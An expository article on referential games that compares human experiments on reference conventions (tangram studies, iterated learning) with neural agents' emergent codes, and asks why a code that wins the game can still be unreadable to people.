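# Referential games as a test of whether people can understand machine-learned communication

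## The referential game and why success at it does not make a code readable

A referential game is a cooperative game for two players, a sender and a receiver. Both usually see the same few items, but only the sender knows which one is the target. The sender transmits a message, the receiver uses it to pick an item, and both win if that item is the target. Psychologists have had people play such games since the 1960s to study how speakers refer to things. More recently, machine-learning researchers have had pairs of neural networks play them. These networks often start with no language and develop an emergent code, which is a mapping between messages and meanings that nobody taught them. In some studies, researchers then replace the trained receiver with a person.

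Testing whether people can understand the networks' code requires a human participant, because the networks' score does not measure this. Two networks can win nearly every round with a code that no human could follow. This is possible because of how the game rewards its players, and the philosopher David Lewis gave most of the explanation in a 1969 book about social conventions.

### The rules

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, describe the game with two pictures. A round with K candidates goes as follows.

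1. Chance draws K candidates, C = {c₁, …, c_K}, from a larger stock of items and makes one of them the target, t. The other K − 1 are distractors.
2. The sender learns which candidate is t.
3. The sender picks a message m from a fixed set of possible messages, V. Its rule for picking, its policy, is a function s, so that m = s(C, t).
4. The receiver sees the candidates and the message, but not which candidate is the target. Its own policy r gives its choice, r(C, m).
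5. If r(C, m) = t, both players receive a payoff of 1. Otherwise both receive 0.

Communication success is the share of rounds in which the receiver picks the target picture. With K pictures to choose from, a receiver that ignores the message still succeeds in 1/K of rounds on average, which is 50% for two pictures and 20% for five.

In the two-picture experiments, the sender's network always took in the target first, while the receiver's took in the pictures in random order. If both had used the same order, two symbols meaning "left" and "right" would have won every round without describing anything. Some versions hide the distractors from the sender. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) showed the sender only the target, so that m = s(t), and allowed messages of several symbols.

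### Lewis's signalling game

The referential game is a variant of the signalling game in Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, gives the usual form of the signalling game. Nature picks one of N states. The sender observes the state and sends one of N signals, and the receiver observes only the signal and performs one of N acts. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players get a payoff of 1 when the receiver performs it. In the referential game, the state is which item is the target, and the act is pointing at an item. Lewis called a pair of sender and receiver policies a signalling system when the act always fits the state.

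The standard illustration comes from Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere, which Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, work through. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether British troops are coming by land or by sea. Revere, who must arrange the defence, can see only the lanterns in the belfry. Each man has two sensible policies, and the payoffs (sexton's, then Revere's) are these:

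| | Revere takes one lantern to mean land, two to mean sea | Revere takes one lantern to mean sea, two to mean land |
|---|---|---|
| Sexton hangs one for land, two for sea | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sexton hangs one for sea, two for land | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each of the table's two winning cells is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither man can do better by changing his policy alone. "One if by sea" would have worked just as well, as long as both men expected the same thing of each other. A passer-by who didn't know the plan could have seen the lantern but not known what it meant.

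Lewis defined a convention, roughly, as a regularity that the members of a population follow, expect one another to follow, and want to follow so long as the others do, provided there is some other regularity they would have followed on the same terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that this last condition captures how conventions are arbitrary. The definition also ties a convention to a population, and a person who takes over as receiver comes from outside the population of two in which the code developed. *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020) notes that even among artificial agents, adding just one more makes Lewis's game substantially harder, because what works with the present partner may fail with the next.

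### Counting the perfect codes

Suppose there are three objects, a dog, a cup and a tree, and all three are shown in every round. The sender has three signals, which are only numbered symbols to the networks, but someone has printed them as the English words "dog", "cup" and "tree". A perfect code gives each object its own signal, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 perfect codes.

| Signal for the dog | Signal for the cup | Signal for the tree | Objects an English reader gets right |
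|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | "cup" | "tree" | 3 |
| "dog" | "tree" | "cup" | 1 |
| "tree" | "cup" | "dog" | 1 |
| "cup" | "dog" | "tree" | 1 |
| "cup" | "tree" | "dog" | 0 |
| "tree" | "dog" | "cup" | 0 |

Two players who share the code in any row earn full payoff. The English reader succeeds fully only with the top row. Averaged over the six rows, the reader identifies one object in three, the same as by guessing. More generally, with N objects and N signals, each object has a 1 in N chance of carrying its ordinary name if all codes are equally likely, so a reader who trusts the ordinary names has an expected score of 1/N.

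The chance that a perfect code fully matches the reader's vocabulary falls quickly as objects and signals are added. Ten objects and ten signals allow 10! = 3,628,800 perfect codes. Only one of these is a full match, and about 37% give no object its usual name. If the sender can choose its ten signals from a stock of 100, there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ perfect codes, not counting those with synonyms.

The calculation treats all codes as equally likely, but among people they seldom are. Strangers who need to coordinate often settle on whatever option stands out to both of them, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Some philosophers therefore treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, depending on how likely a given solution is to arise. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, grants that natural salience may have helped many signalling systems get started, and treats its absence as the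 worst case.

Networks that start from nothing choose their labels arbitrarily, so symbol 7 is no more doglike than symbol 12. It is less clear whether the groupings behind the labels are also arbitrary. In the two-picture experiments, objects with similar representations in the vision network that supplied the images tended to receive the same symbol. If only the labels were arbitrary, a short dictionary would make the code readable. The code is harder to understand when the groupings don't correspond to anything a person would notice.

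### How a code emerges

A code can arise without anyone choosing it from the 3,628,800 possibilities. Skyrms shows how blind reinforcement can produce one, using a model with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. The sender has an urn for each state, containing a red ball for signal 1 and a black ball for signal 2. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing a ball for each act. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the matching signal. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the matching act. If the act is right, each player returns the drawn ball and adds another of the same colour.

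The first rounds are guesswork, but each success makes the same pair of draws a little more likely next time, and the advantage compounds. Skyrms reports a proof that this process reaches a signalling system with probability one. Which of the two systems it reaches depends on the early draws. The proof covers only this simplest game. In related evolutionary models with three states, some populations end up in what Skyrms calls partial pooling, where the sender uses one signal for two states and the receiver has to guess between them.

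Neural agents go through much the same process on a larger scale. A neural agent is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, that plays as sender or receiver. The sender's network takes in the target as a list of numbers and computes a probability for each symbol, and the program draws a symbol according to those probabilities. The receiver's network takes in the symbol and the candidates and computes a probability for each candidate. At the start, the weights encode no connection between symbols and pictures, so the messages are noise. Over thousands of rounds, a training algorithm adjusts the weights of both networks to make choices that earned a payoff more probable. As success increases, the sender's symbols begin to vary regularly with the targets, and the receiver's choices begin to vary regularly with the symbols. A code emerges when this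 regularity forms with the payoff as the only source of instruction.

### What a winning code can look like

The payoff depends only on whether r(C, m) = t, meaning that the receiver picks the target t from the candidates C when given the message m. Training will therefore keep any code that lets this one receiver tell these candidates apart. In the two-picture game, the photographs showed 463 kinds of object, but one type of sender, with as many as 100 symbols available, used only two and reached 99% success.

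Lazaridou and colleagues observed that those two symbols corresponded loosely to living and non-living things. That seems like a distinction a person could use, but it cannot be the whole code. If the sender only put each target into one of two classes, both pictures would fall in the same class in at least about half of all random pairs. The receiver would have to guess between them, so success could not rise much above 75%. Success reached 99%, so the choice of symbol must have depended on a comparison between the two pictures.

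An earlier pilot suggests what such a comparison might be. In *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*, Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016) restricted a sender to two symbols and then inspected its weights. The sender followed rules such as sending symbol 1 if the third number in the internal description of the target was larger than the third number for the other picture. They conceded that no strategy is more efficient with only two symbols, but they called the resulting meanings ad hoc and of no use outside the game, and said they would not want agents to learn them.

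A vague code can also succeed if the distractors are easy. In the 2018 experiments, which used five candidates, senders limited to two symbols per message produced just 31 different messages for 363 concepts, or 11 to 12 concepts per message. The success rate was still 92%, which rough arithmetic can explain. If the messages divided the concepts evenly, each of the four randomly drawn distractors would share the target's message only about 3% of the time, so the message would single out the target in nearly nine rounds out of ten. A person trying to work out what one of these messages meant would face about a dozen concepts with perhaps little in common.

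### Three questions behind "interpretable"

Researchers often complain that people cannot read these codes. *Emergent Communication* (2022) lists a lack of interpretability among the known failings of emergent protocols, and *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) describes it as extremely difficult to get agents to coordinate in a human-friendly way. But "interpretable" may mean that an untrained person can act on a message, that a person can learn the code, or that an analyst can state what a message means. A code can meet one of these standards and fail another, and each requires a different experiment.

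The human-receiver test checks whether an untrained person can act on a message by having that person take the receiver's role and choose. When Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni ran a test of this sort with two pictures, people chose correctly 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The researchers had also trained the sender to label photographs, which let them show each symbol to people as an English word. If people had seen only symbol numbers, they could only have guessed. The result therefore applies to the code combined with those English words.

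To find out whether people can learn the code, an experimenter has to let them practise, with feedback or worked examples, and then test them on new items. The items must be new because people could easily memorise a scrambled ten-object code, even though it would leave a newcomer at chance. A large code is learnable only if it has some pattern that carries over to new items. There is evidence of such a pattern in at least one case. Lazaridou and colleagues allowed messages of up to ten symbols and tested the networks on 100 concepts held back from training. 98% of the sender's messages were new, and the trained receiver still picked the target 81.6% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. This does not mean that a person could extend the pattern, and a single test on newcomers would not show whether people could learn to do so.

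Analysts can study what a message means without a human player. They inspect the weights, or collect the items that prompt each symbol and compare the collections with human categories. This is still difficult, and *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) lists untangling the meanings of emergent languages among the field's challenges. An answer also may not help anyone playing the game. For example, the rule about the third number is explicit, but a person looking at two photographs cannot apply it.

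Players can also succeed at the game without settling exactly what a signal means. Revere responds correctly to a single lantern every time, but Lepore and Stone point out that Lewis's account does not settle whether the lantern means that the British are coming by land or that Revere should prepare the land defences.

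## What the game has shown about communication between people

Pairs of people who play a referential game repeatedly also develop names that outsiders find hard to follow. They begin with a shared language, which the networks lack, and in most experiments they can answer each other. Even so, within half an hour two people may settle on a name for a picture that few other pairs would choose. A person's failure to follow a machine's code is therefore not enough to show that the code is unlike human communication. Researchers also need to know how well outsiders follow the names that pairs of people develop.

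### Shorter descriptions and the listener's replies

In the 1960s the psychologists Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had people describe abstract drawings that had no obvious names. The sender described four drawings so that a partner could put the same drawings in the sender's order. The same few drawings came up many times, and one sender shortened a description from "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" to "the inverted martini glass", then "the martini glass", and finally "the martini".

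Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, contrast this result with David Olson's 1970 theory that a speaker chooses a description just sufficient to tell the target from the alternatives. If nothing else affected that choice, the sender would have needed the long description every time, because the drawing was no easier to tell from its alternatives on the tenth occasion than on the first.

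In 1966, Krauss and Weinheimer tested whether senders needed a partner's replies to shorten their descriptions. Some senders had a partner who responded with remarks such as "uh-huh" and "which one?", while others spoke into a tape recorder for partners who would listen later. The average description fell from ten words to two when the partner replied, but descriptions did not get shorter when senders spoke to the recorder. Both groups repeated the task, so being tired of repetition cannot by itself explain the shorter descriptions.

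The partner in these experiments worked for the experimenters, so they could control the replies but learned little about what an ordinary listener contributes. Clark and his colleague Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs took up that question twenty years later.

### Tangrams and the collaborative account

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated eight pairs of Stanford students with an opaque screen between the partners. Both partners had the same 12 cards, each showing a tangram, a black silhouette made of seven simple shapes. The sender (psychologists usually say "director") had the cards in a set order, and the receiver (or "matcher") had to arrange the other set in the same order. The two could talk as much as they liked. Each pair played six rounds in about 25 minutes, and the experimenters shuffled the cards between rounds.

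One sender described a figure on the first pass as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. On the third pass it was "the person ice skating, with two arms", and from the fourth pass on it was "the ice skater". The other pairs' talk changed in much the same way:

| | First pass | Sixth pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Sender's speaking turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
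| Figures placed after one description and a simple acceptance | 18% | 84% |
| Times senders corrected themselves, all pairs together | 85 | 6 |

Receivers put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used the recordings to argue against what they called the literary model of reference, in which a speaker refers to things much as an author does for distant readers. The author's work is done once a phrase is on the page. In their own account, the sender presents a description, and the reference is complete only when both players believe that the receiver has understood it well enough to go on. A receiver can accept a description by saying "okay" or by letting the conversation continue. If the receiver doesn't accept it, the players keep working on it.

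For example, one sender called a figure "the rabbit", and the receiver answered with a drawn-out "uh". The sender took this as a request for more and added that the rabbit was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. The receiver then said "okay". Neither had planned the description that worked, and the sender would have stopped at "the rabbit" if the receiver had accepted it.

The layout of the task could explain some of the saving in words. Fewer cards remain as the receiver places them, so later ones need less description. On the first pass, senders used about 4.6 fewer words with each successive position. Every pass starts with 12 unplaced cards, so the same decline should appear each time, but by the sixth pass it was only 0.4 words per position. Some of that change is unavoidable because the average description went from 41 words to eight, but the decline also fell by about half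 relative to the average, from 11% per position to 5%. This fits the idea that the pairs had come to rely on names they had already agreed on, whichever cards were left.

### How a pair's name becomes a convention

"The ice skater" is a convention, in Lewis's sense, between two people. Another name would have worked just as well, and someone else in the experiment called the same figure "the ballerina".

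Clark and Bangerter call such an agreement about how to see a thing a "conceptual pact". The term comes from an experiment that Brennan and Clark published in 1996. In one condition, the array of pictures included three shoes, so senders had to say something like "the dress shoe". The experimenters then switched to an array in which that was the only shoe. "The shoe" would have been enough, but most senders went on saying "the dress shoe" to the same partner. With a new partner, they tended to drop the extra word. The sender's choice of words depended on what the pair had said before as well as on the pictures in view.

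Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe the process as accumulating common ground, the knowledge that each partner can assume the other shares. Each time the receiver accepts a description, the pair add it to their common ground, and the sender can use it in the next message.

Psychologists disagree about how closely listeners tie a name to the person they agreed it with. In a 2002 experiment by Barr and Keysar, people who had settled on names with one speaker found the objects about as quickly when a new speaker used the same names. If listeners had tied the names strictly to the first speaker, the new speaker should have slowed them down. A name can therefore come from one pair's shared history and still work for anyone who knows it, so the difficulty for an outsider is learning the name.

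### What an overhearer misses

In *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989), Schober and Clark added a third person to the tangram task to test how well outsiders understand a pair's conversation. This overhearer listened to everything the pair said and tried to put the same figures in the same order, but could not speak. Overhearers matched fewer figures than receivers did.

Overhearers did worse in two experiments. In one, they worked from a tape recording, so they might have done worse only because they were not there, but in the other, all three people sat in the same room. Vocabulary could not have been the cause, since everyone spoke the same language and heard the same words.

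The collaborative account explains the gap. A sender stops describing a figure when the receiver accepts the description, whether or not the overhearer has found the right card. If the receiver sees the rabbit at once, the pair moves on to the next figure, and an overhearer who hasn't seen it can't ask about the ears. The pair may also settle on an unusual way of seeing the figure. Clark and Bangerter report that one name for a certain tangram was "the whale", while other people described the same figure as a bag of rice or a stretched stop sign.

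Schober and Clark also found that overhearers who started listening on the third pass did worse than those who had listened from the beginning. By the third pass, the pair had dropped many of the details that first linked a name to its figure. Newcomers also identified more targets when they heard a pair's descriptions in the original order than in reverse (Murfitt and McAllister, 2001).

Outsiders in these experiments did worse than the players but far better than chance, so human conventions are still partly readable to people who don't know their history. Someone given "the whale" and twelve silhouettes can look for the one that most resembles a whale. In a 1987 study, Clark and Schaefer had pairs try to disguise what they meant, and people listening in could still often work out the target.

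A person who plays the receiver in a test of a neural code usually has both of the overhearer's disadvantages, because they cannot question the sender and they join after the networks have finished developing the code. They may also share no vocabulary with the networks. Any of these could cause a low score, but only the lack of shared vocabulary is specific to machines.

### The Stanford tangram corpus

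Eight pairs of students are too few to measure precisely how well people play. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) reports a much larger set of games. The researchers recruited 480 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paired them to play by text chat. Some pairs rearranged a whole board of tangrams as in 1986, but the analysis covers a version with one target figure at a time.

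In that version, both players saw 12 tangrams in a grid, which the program scrambled for every round. The program highlighted the target for the sender, who typed a message. The receiver could type back or click on a tangram. Both players then saw whether the choice was right. Each game had 72 rounds, so each tangram was the target six times. The published corpus has 83 complete games of this kind, with 7,867 messages.

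A receiver guessing at random among the 12 figures would be right 8.33% of the time. On the first pass, receivers who stayed silent were right 77% of the time and those who sent a message 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison is also weak evidence about the value of asking questions, because Hawkins and colleagues did not control which receivers sent messages. Receivers may well have sent them when the description was difficult, which would hide some of the benefit.

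Researchers have since used these figures as a benchmark for computer programs that play the receiver. *TRACE* (2026), for instance, takes 77% as the accuracy of people who acted on the sender's first message alone. This is not quite accurate, because senders could type several messages in a round even if the receiver said nothing, so some of the silent receivers had more than the first message to work with. Measuring how well people do with a single message would require an experiment that allowed only one.

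Hawkins and colleagues report that most pairs were close to perfect by the last pass. Bingham (2026), in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, cites a study by Zhao and Conwell in which human accuracy rose from 78% on the first pass to 96% on the sixth. But elsewhere Bingham says the same study found a rise from 77% to only 80%. The 96% figure fits much better with what Hawkins and colleagues report, but it is best treated as approximate.

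The researchers also removed eight pairs, about one in 11 of those who had otherwise qualified, because they seemed to be guessing or rushing. These pairs got eight or fewer figures right on at least four of the six passes. Removing them is reasonable if the aim is to study how conventions form, but it means the reported accuracy describes people who were trying. A machine experiment that kept its careless participants would look worse by comparison.

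The messages help to explain why outsiders can only partly follow a convention. Hawkins and colleagues found that 57% of the words in a sender's final descriptions had appeared in that sender's first description of the same tangram. Pairs mostly arrived at a name by shortening a description. A word that a sender used for only one of the 12 tangrams on the first pass was more likely to last than a word used for several. The most distinctive word in a first description was still there at the end in 24% to 31% of cases, compared with 2.5% to 6.6% for a word picked at random.

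This is a sensible way to shorten a message, because "rabbit" singles out a figure better than "left" does if half the figures lean left. But which words are distinctive depends on how the sender described the other 11 figures, and a newcomer has not seen those descriptions.

Hawkins and colleagues measured how far the pairs' names differed by converting each description into a list of numbers, using a method that gives similar numbers to words with similar uses. A pair's descriptions of a figure became more stable from pass to pass, while descriptions from different pairs grew further apart. Even pairs who began with similar descriptions could end up with different names.

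Receivers influenced this process mainly at the start. Three quarters of them sent at least one message during the first pass, but only 4% did so during the last. Senders also shortened their next description of a figure more when the receiver had chosen correctly than when the receiver had chosen wrongly. The networks described earlier learn from this kind of feedback alone.

### Languages that people learn and pass on

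Tangram players start with English, so their games cannot reveal how a code acquires a structure in the first place. Simon Kirby and his colleagues studied this with small artificial languages. Kirby, Cornish and Smith described the first of these experiments in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2008). It had no receiver and so was not a referential game. Instead, each participant learned labels that came from the one before, as in the game of telephone:

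1. The experimenters made 27 pictures by combining three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement, and gave each picture a random made-up label.
2. The first participant studied 14 of the pictures with their labels, and then had to type a label for all 27, including the 13 they had never seen.
3. The experimenters took these answers, mistakes included, and used 14 of them to teach the next participant.
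4. The chain continued in this way through ten participants, who did not know that their labels came from another learner.

Later participants learned their labels more accurately than earlier ones, although nobody had tried to improve the language. In the first version of the experiment, however, the languages became easier to learn mostly because they lost distinctions. In one chain, every picture that moved horizontally ended up with the same label, so a sender could not use that language to distinguish a red square from a blue triangle if both were moving horizontally.

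The experimenters then made one change. If a participant had used the same label for several pictures, the next person's training set included only one of them. The chains now preserved many more distinct labels, and the labels developed meaningful parts. In one language, the beginning of a label indicated the picture's colour and the end its movement, so a participant could produce a reasonable label for a picture they had never seen.

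Structure helps a language survive being passed on because learners can work out labels they haven't seen. If all 27 labels are unrelated, a learner who has seen 14 can only guess at the other 13, so original labels are lost and replaced with guesses. If each label instead has one part for shape, one for colour and one for movement, the whole language consists of nine parts, and learners have many opportunities to learn each part because it recurs in many labels. When the 14 training pictures are chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the nine features is missing from them is only about 1 in 730, so a learner who spots the pattern can nearly always reconstruct the complete set.

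Removing duplicate labels was an artificial substitute for the need to be understood. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015), Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith replaced it with a referential game. Pairs of participants learned labels for 12 pictures, which combined three shapes with four fill patterns, and then used them to identify pictures for each other. In some groups a new pair learned from the previous pair's labels and took over the game, while in others the same pair kept playing.

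The languages that passed through new pairs developed structure. When one pair kept playing, their language still distinguished the pictures but did not develop systematic parts. Kirby and colleagues explain this structure as a compromise between two pressures. New learners favour a language simple enough to learn from limited exposure, while players who must identify pictures favour one that keeps different things distinct. A single pair has little need for simplicity once both players have memorised the labels.

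The experiments used small languages and few chains. The participants already knew a natural language whose words have parts, which may have made them quick to notice or invent such patterns. The comparison is still relevant to neural codes, because two networks that train only with each other are more like the single pair than the chain. They have to communicate but never have to teach a newcomer, so their training does not favour a code that is easy to learn.

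### Choosing the right human comparison

A person's score on a machine's messages is hard to interpret without a human-human baseline, which is the score people get when another person sends the messages. The 77% for silent tangram receivers is a poor baseline for the 68% in the two-picture test by Lazaridou and colleagues, because the tangram players had 12 figures to choose from instead of two photographs. A better baseline would be how often people succeed on the same pairs of photographs when a person picks the one-word hint.

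The baseline has to use the same pictures, because some are much harder to describe than others. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment, the hardest tangram took an average of 26.5 words per pass and the easiest took 9.7. The baseline should also put the same limits on messages, because a human sender who can type whole sentences has an advantage over a network that can send only one symbol.

The other choice is whether to compare the person with a participant or an onlooker. A receiver in a tangram game helps to form the convention, and an overhearer has to work out a convention that two other people have formed. Machine tests can put a person in either position:

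| What the person does in the machine test | The closest human comparison |
|---|---|
| Receives isolated messages from agents that have finished training | A newcomer who receives messages from the last pass of a human game |
| Watches two agents develop a code, then tries to use it | An overhearer who has listened since the first pass |
| Plays many rounds with one agent and sees the result of each | A tangram receiver who gets results but cannot reply |
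| Plays with an agent that can answer questions | A tangram receiver who can talk freely |

The 96% that established pairs may reach is too high a standard for isolated messages, because those receivers helped make the names they heard. First-pass descriptions are also a poor match, because the sender writes them for someone who doesn't know the pair's shorthand. Last-pass messages are closer to what a trained network sends. Robert Hawkins and co-authors found in 2023 that newcomers did better with messages from one pair's game than with a mixture from ten, so if all the machine messages come from a single sender, a fair comparison would take all the human messages from a single pair.

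## How neural agents learn a code in the game

Lazaridou and colleagues trained networks on pairs of photographs, giving them only a 1 or a 0 after each round to learn from, and the networks came to win almost every game. Other researchers soon found that a winning code could have little to do with what the photographs showed. This work dates from 2017 to 2019, and agents have since become much better at sharing a code. The early experiments still give the clearest explanation of why a working code can be so hard for a person to read.

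### From photographs to a reward

The experiment used 100 photographs of each of its 463 kinds of object. A vision network already trained to recognise objects converted each photograph into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the agents received these vectors instead of the photographs. Some agents received 1,000 numbers from the network's output layer, and others received 4,096 from the layer before it.

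A training round had six steps.

1. The program drew two concepts at random, took one photograph of each, and made one of them the target.
2. The sender's network reduced each vector to a shorter list of 50 numbers, called an embedding. From the two embeddings it computed a score z for each symbol in its vocabulary, which had either 10 or 100 symbols.
3. The program turned the scores into probabilities. Apart from a scaling constant, the probability of symbol m was p(m) = exp(z_m) / Σ exp(z_j), where the sum runs over all the symbols. It then drew one symbol according to these probabilities.
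4. The receiver's network made its own embeddings of the symbol and the two photographs. It computed the dot product of the symbol with each photograph by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.
5. The program turned the two dot products into probabilities in the same way and drew the receiver's choice.
6. The reward R was 1 if the choice was the target and 0 if it was not, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights of both networks.

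The dot product measures how well a symbol fits a photograph. If embeddings had only two numbers, a symbol at (1, −1) would have a dot product of 0.7 with a photograph at (0.9, 0.2) and −0.7 with one at (0.1, 0.8). The formula in step 3 would then give the first photograph an 80% chance of being chosen.

The training algorithm, called REINFORCE, changes the weights θ by

Δθ = η · R · ∇ log p(choice),

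where η is a small step size and ∇ log p(choice) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the same choice more likely. Suppose the sender gave symbol 7 a probability of 0.1, the program drew it, and the receiver picked the target. The update then pushes the score of symbol 7 up in proportion to 0.9 and pushes every other score down in proportion to that symbol's own probability. If the receiver picked the wrong photograph, R is 0 and the round changes nothing.

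As in Skyrms's urn model, associations that help win games gradually come to dominate. The formula has no term for what a photograph shows or what a person would call it.

Lazaridou and colleagues trained the agents for 50,000 games, updating the weights in batches of 32, and then tested them on 10,000 more.

### Two symbols or fifty-eight

The sender had one of two designs. The "informed" sender compared each number in one embedding with the number in the same position in the other. The "agnostic" sender had no such built-in comparison and could combine the numbers in any way. Both designs won nearly every game, but they used very different codes.

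| Sender | Symbols available | Numbers per photograph | Symbols used | Success | Purity | Purity above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 100 | 1,000 | 58 | 100% | 46% | 27 points |
| Informed | 100 | 4,096 | 38 | 100% | 41% | 23 points |
| Informed | 10 | either | 10 | 100% | 32–35% | 17–18 points |
| Agnostic | 10 or 100 | either | 2 | 99% | 19–21% | 15 points |

Success barely differs between the rows, so the reward hardly favoured one code over another. The number of symbols used depended on the sender's architecture. Lazaridou and colleagues needed about 50 dimensions to summarise which symbols the informed sender used for which pairs, so the extra symbols were more than synonyms for the same two messages.

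Two symbols can be enough because the receiver has only two possible answers. Choosing between two equally likely answers takes one bit of information, and choosing among K takes log₂ K bits. The agents need only a rule for telling the two photographs in any pair apart. Suppose both agents compute a number g for each photograph, such as the brightness of its top left corner. The sender transmits symbol 1 if g is higher for the target than for the distractor, and symbol 2 if it is lower. The receiver picks the photograph with the higher g if it receives symbol 1 and the one with the lower g if it receives symbol 2. They win every round in which the two photographs have different values of g.

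Any g works if both networks compute it the same way. In the earlier pilot, one such g was the third number in the internal description of each picture. Neither symbol stands for a kind of object under such a rule, since the same photograph of a dog gets symbol 1 next to a darker picture and symbol 2 next to a brighter one.

This shortcut stops working when there are more candidates. In a set of ten pictures, two symbols can direct a receiver to at most two different ones, so success cannot exceed 20%. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained agents with two symbols and ten photographs of faces, and the agents succeeded 19.84% of the time.

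### Measuring purity

To see whether symbols corresponded to human categories, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each. Psychologists had sorted the same objects into 20 categories, such as weapon and mammal. The researchers compared the two groupings by measuring purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group.

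Ten objects and three symbols are enough to show the calculation:

| Symbol | Objects in its group | Commonest category | Objects in that category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, cow, horse, gun | mammal | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | apple, pear, car | fruit | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | sword, rifle, van | weapon | 2 of 3 |

Seven of the ten objects match, so purity is 70%. Dealing the same ten objects at random into groups of four, three and three would give an average purity of 49%, so the code is only 21 percentage points above chance.

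Small groups tend to look pure by chance, and a code with a separate symbol for every object would score 100% whatever its symbols meant. The experiment's two best-known purity figures, 46% for the informed sender's 58-symbol code and about 20% for the two-symbol codes, are therefore not directly comparable. Chance alone would have given the 58-symbol code about 19% and the two-symbol codes about 5%. Subtracting these chance levels reduces the informed sender's advantage from about 26 points to 12.

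Having few symbols also limits the maximum purity score. A two-symbol code can score no more than the share of objects in the two largest categories, which would be 10% if all 20 categories were the same size. A code that perfectly separated living from non-living things would therefore get a low score, even though people would easily understand it.

### Different photographs of the same thing

Lazaridou and colleagues tried to discourage rules like the one about brightness by giving the two agents different photographs. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The brightness of one corner would then be unreliable, so the agents would have to use something the two dogs had in common.

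The informed sender still reached 100% success, and the agnostic one reached 92% or 98%, depending on its vocabulary. Lazaridou and colleagues reported a small increase in purity, which they took as a sign that the symbols had become more conceptual. Their chance-adjusted figures give less support to this reading:

| Sender (4,096 numbers per photograph) | Purity, same photographs | Purity, different photographs |
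|---|---|---|
| Informed, 100 symbols | 41% (23 points above chance) | 45% (21 above) |
| Informed, 10 symbols | 32% (17 above) | 37% (19 above) |
| Agnostic, 100 symbols | 19% (15 above) | 23% (7 above) |
| Agnostic, 10 symbols | 21% (15 above) | 28% (12 above) |

Raw purity rose in all four cases, but the margin over chance fell in three of them.

### What the agents were comparing

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated both versions of the game with the informed sender, using 100 sets of starting weights for each version. They examined the agents' embeddings as well as their symbols.

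Bouchacourt and Baroni used representational similarity analysis to compare the sender with the receiver. They calculated how similar each pair of photographs was according to the sender's embeddings, did the same with the receiver's, and correlated the two lists of similarities. A correlation near 1 means that the two networks treat the same pairs as alike. The researchers also compared each agent with the original vectors from the vision network, which tend to place photographs of the same kind of object close together. They counted a run as successful if the agents won at least 80% of games.

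| Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and original vectors | Receiver and original vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, 96 successful | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs, 4 failed | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs, 19 successful | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs, 81 failed | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In the first game, the successful agents' embeddings agreed almost perfectly with each other but had diverged from the original vectors. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original vectors but −0.27 in the sender's embeddings, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. Bouchacourt and Baroni liken this to the conceptual pacts people make in conversation, because the agents had settled on a shared way of seeing the pictures. But an outsider who hears a tangram's name knows what to look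 for, whereas nobody looking at the cabin and the telephone could have guessed that the agents treated them as nearly the same.

Different photographs helped a little, but most of those runs failed. The perfect score Lazaridou and colleagues reported for this version may have depended on a lucky start or on a detail of their set-up.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Each "picture" was a vector of random numbers that depicted nothing. They tested the best agents from each game on all three kinds of input, where guessing would give 50%:

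| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

They also showed the sender 1,000 pairs of noise vectors twice, with a different vector as the target each time. The sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs. A rule that compares g for the two pictures would produce this result, because swapping the target reverses the comparison.

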